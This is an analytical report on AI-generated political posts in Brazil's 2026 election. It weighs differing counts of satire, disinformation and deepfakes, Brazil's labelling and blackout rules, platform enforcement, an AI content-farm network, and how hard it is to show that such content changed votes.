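Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab got a different result, classifying 250 of the 413 posts they counted, about 60%, as satire and the other 163 as disinformation. They seem to have had no separate category for promotion, Lupa's largest, so the figures do not show that campaign content became less funny after August. Nearly two thirds of the posts had no label. Anonymous users published most of the posts that were unlabelled or contained disinformation, and the groups suspected that platforms were not moderating synthetic content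 properly even though they offered labelling tools.

Among candidates, Flávio Bolsonaro had shared the most such posts, 13, followed by Mário Frias, a federal deputy from his Liberal Party, with 10. The party itself had shared 28, and the Workers' Party four. These are small numbers for seven and a half months, and judging which party was more careless would require knowing how many AI posts each published in total.

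### How many of the posts were illegal?

Lupa's total does not measure how many posts broke the rules, because it includes labelled AI videos that promote a candidate, which are usually lawful. The 549 unlabelled posts are not all violations either. Bezerra's article describes the label as required, but the duty applies to electoral propaganda, and a voter's joke about the president may not be propaganda. Messages in private groups are exempt.

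The same problem is worse for the count that ended on 16 August, because electoral propaganda was not yet lawful. Balduino writes that the electoral courts prohibit unlabelled AI content, but a satirical post from March was probably not propaganda, in which case it needed no label. If it did ask for votes, it was unlawful even with a label.

"Deepfake" also has different meanings across these studies. According to Bezerra, it means material that makes a real person appear to say or do something that never happened. Lupa's figure includes images, while the court's ban covers only audio and video. It isn't clear how many of the 554 were realistic enough for the September test. Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab found that 81% of the posts they studied manipulated the image or voice of a public figure. Since most of the posts were satire, many of these were probably too crude to count as deepfakes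 after 1 September.

The strongest cases for a breach are the 75 unlabelled posts and the 29 deepfakes that came from candidates or parties. The two groups may overlap. A judge would still have to check whether an exemption applied or whether a video looked real.

More than 50 lawsuits were waiting for the court's September ruling, and some may have involved several posts. Lupa had confirmed 282 AI posts from the first 11 days. Even if a large majority of those were legal, the judges could deal with only a small part of what circulated, and much of the enforcement depended on the platforms.

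### Did campaigns respect the blackout?

The blackout around each vote is harder to monitor than labelling, because a researcher has to establish when each clip first appeared.

Lupa's detailed results stop on 28 September, three days before the first blackout. The total of 1,423 came out during the second blackout, but it is a running total, so it doesn't show how many posts appeared in either one. A low number of new posts would also be hard to interpret, because political posting would fall anyway once paid boosting and the campaign ended.

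Bellizze's order against *Tropa do Flávio* also fell within the second blackout. He based it on the post's lack of context, which would have been a reason to remove it at any time in the campaign, so the order is not evidence that the blackout worked.

The platforms' final reports, due on 19 December, could show whether they activated the blackout restrictions as planned. But the companies will be reporting on their own performance, and the court would need to know how many posts they missed, as well as how many they removed, to work out what share they caught.

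### Did AI content change votes?

No presidential candidate won a majority on 4 October, so Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro faced each other in the runoff on 25 October. AI-generated content influenced the contest only if people saw it and some of them voted differently because of it, which the amount of content alone cannot show.

The strongest evidence is on the volume of AI content. There were at least 1,423 AI posts during the campaign, and AI had become much more common since the last elections. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports a 308% increase in AI-made fake content, slightly more than a quadrupling, also from a Lupa study. The mild experience of 2024 is therefore an imperfect guide to 2026.

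Fact-checkers at Aos Fatos found a network of AI content farms with 255 profiles, more than 1,000 posts and 58 million views (Bortolon, 2026, *Fazendas de IA inflam pauta da extrema direita com 255 perfis*). The posts supported the Bolsonaro family and attacked the Supreme Court, and the profiles worked together to spread them further.

This one network had published more posts than Lupa had confirmed by 28 September. The periods may differ, and some of the posts may not have been about the election, but the comparison is another reason to think the tracker missed a great deal. Yuge reports that the court's rules also forbid paying individuals to publish political content, so a farm that paid people to post could break the rules even if it labeled every video correctly.

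The 58 million views came from fewer than 58 million people, since one person can watch dozens of clips from the same network. The average was at most 58,000 views per post, and a few very popular posts may account for most of the total. Many viewers probably supported the Bolsonaros already, because social networks tend to show people more of what they like, and a clip that confirms someone's existing choice does not gain a vote.

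There is much less evidence about the effect on voters. According to the OECD's machine-written entry, the viral posts from February to June misled voters. That may well be true of some people, but a study of what circulated cannot establish it. A voter can also believe a false story about Lula without changing sides, particularly if they already disliked him.

Testing the content's effect on votes would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see it. Asking people what they saw and how they voted would not be enough, because platforms choose whom to show a clip based on the same preferences that decide the vote. Researchers could solve that problem by randomly showing AI clips to some volunteers and not others, but a single viewing in a survey is quite different from weeks of clips in a feed.

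AI content, like chatbot advice, could probably change votes most easily in the races for deputy, where voters know little about the candidates and a few thousand votes can decide a seat. But most of the posts Lupa counted were about the presidential race, so the best data cover the contest where a single fake probably had the least effect.

The effect of AI also depends on what the campaigns would have done without it. A party that could not generate a promotional video would have filmed one or published a photograph, and might have persuaded much the same voters. Attacks can also be made without AI. Flávio Bolsonaro's video used only old footage to suggest that people had used cocaine at a pro-Lula demonstration.
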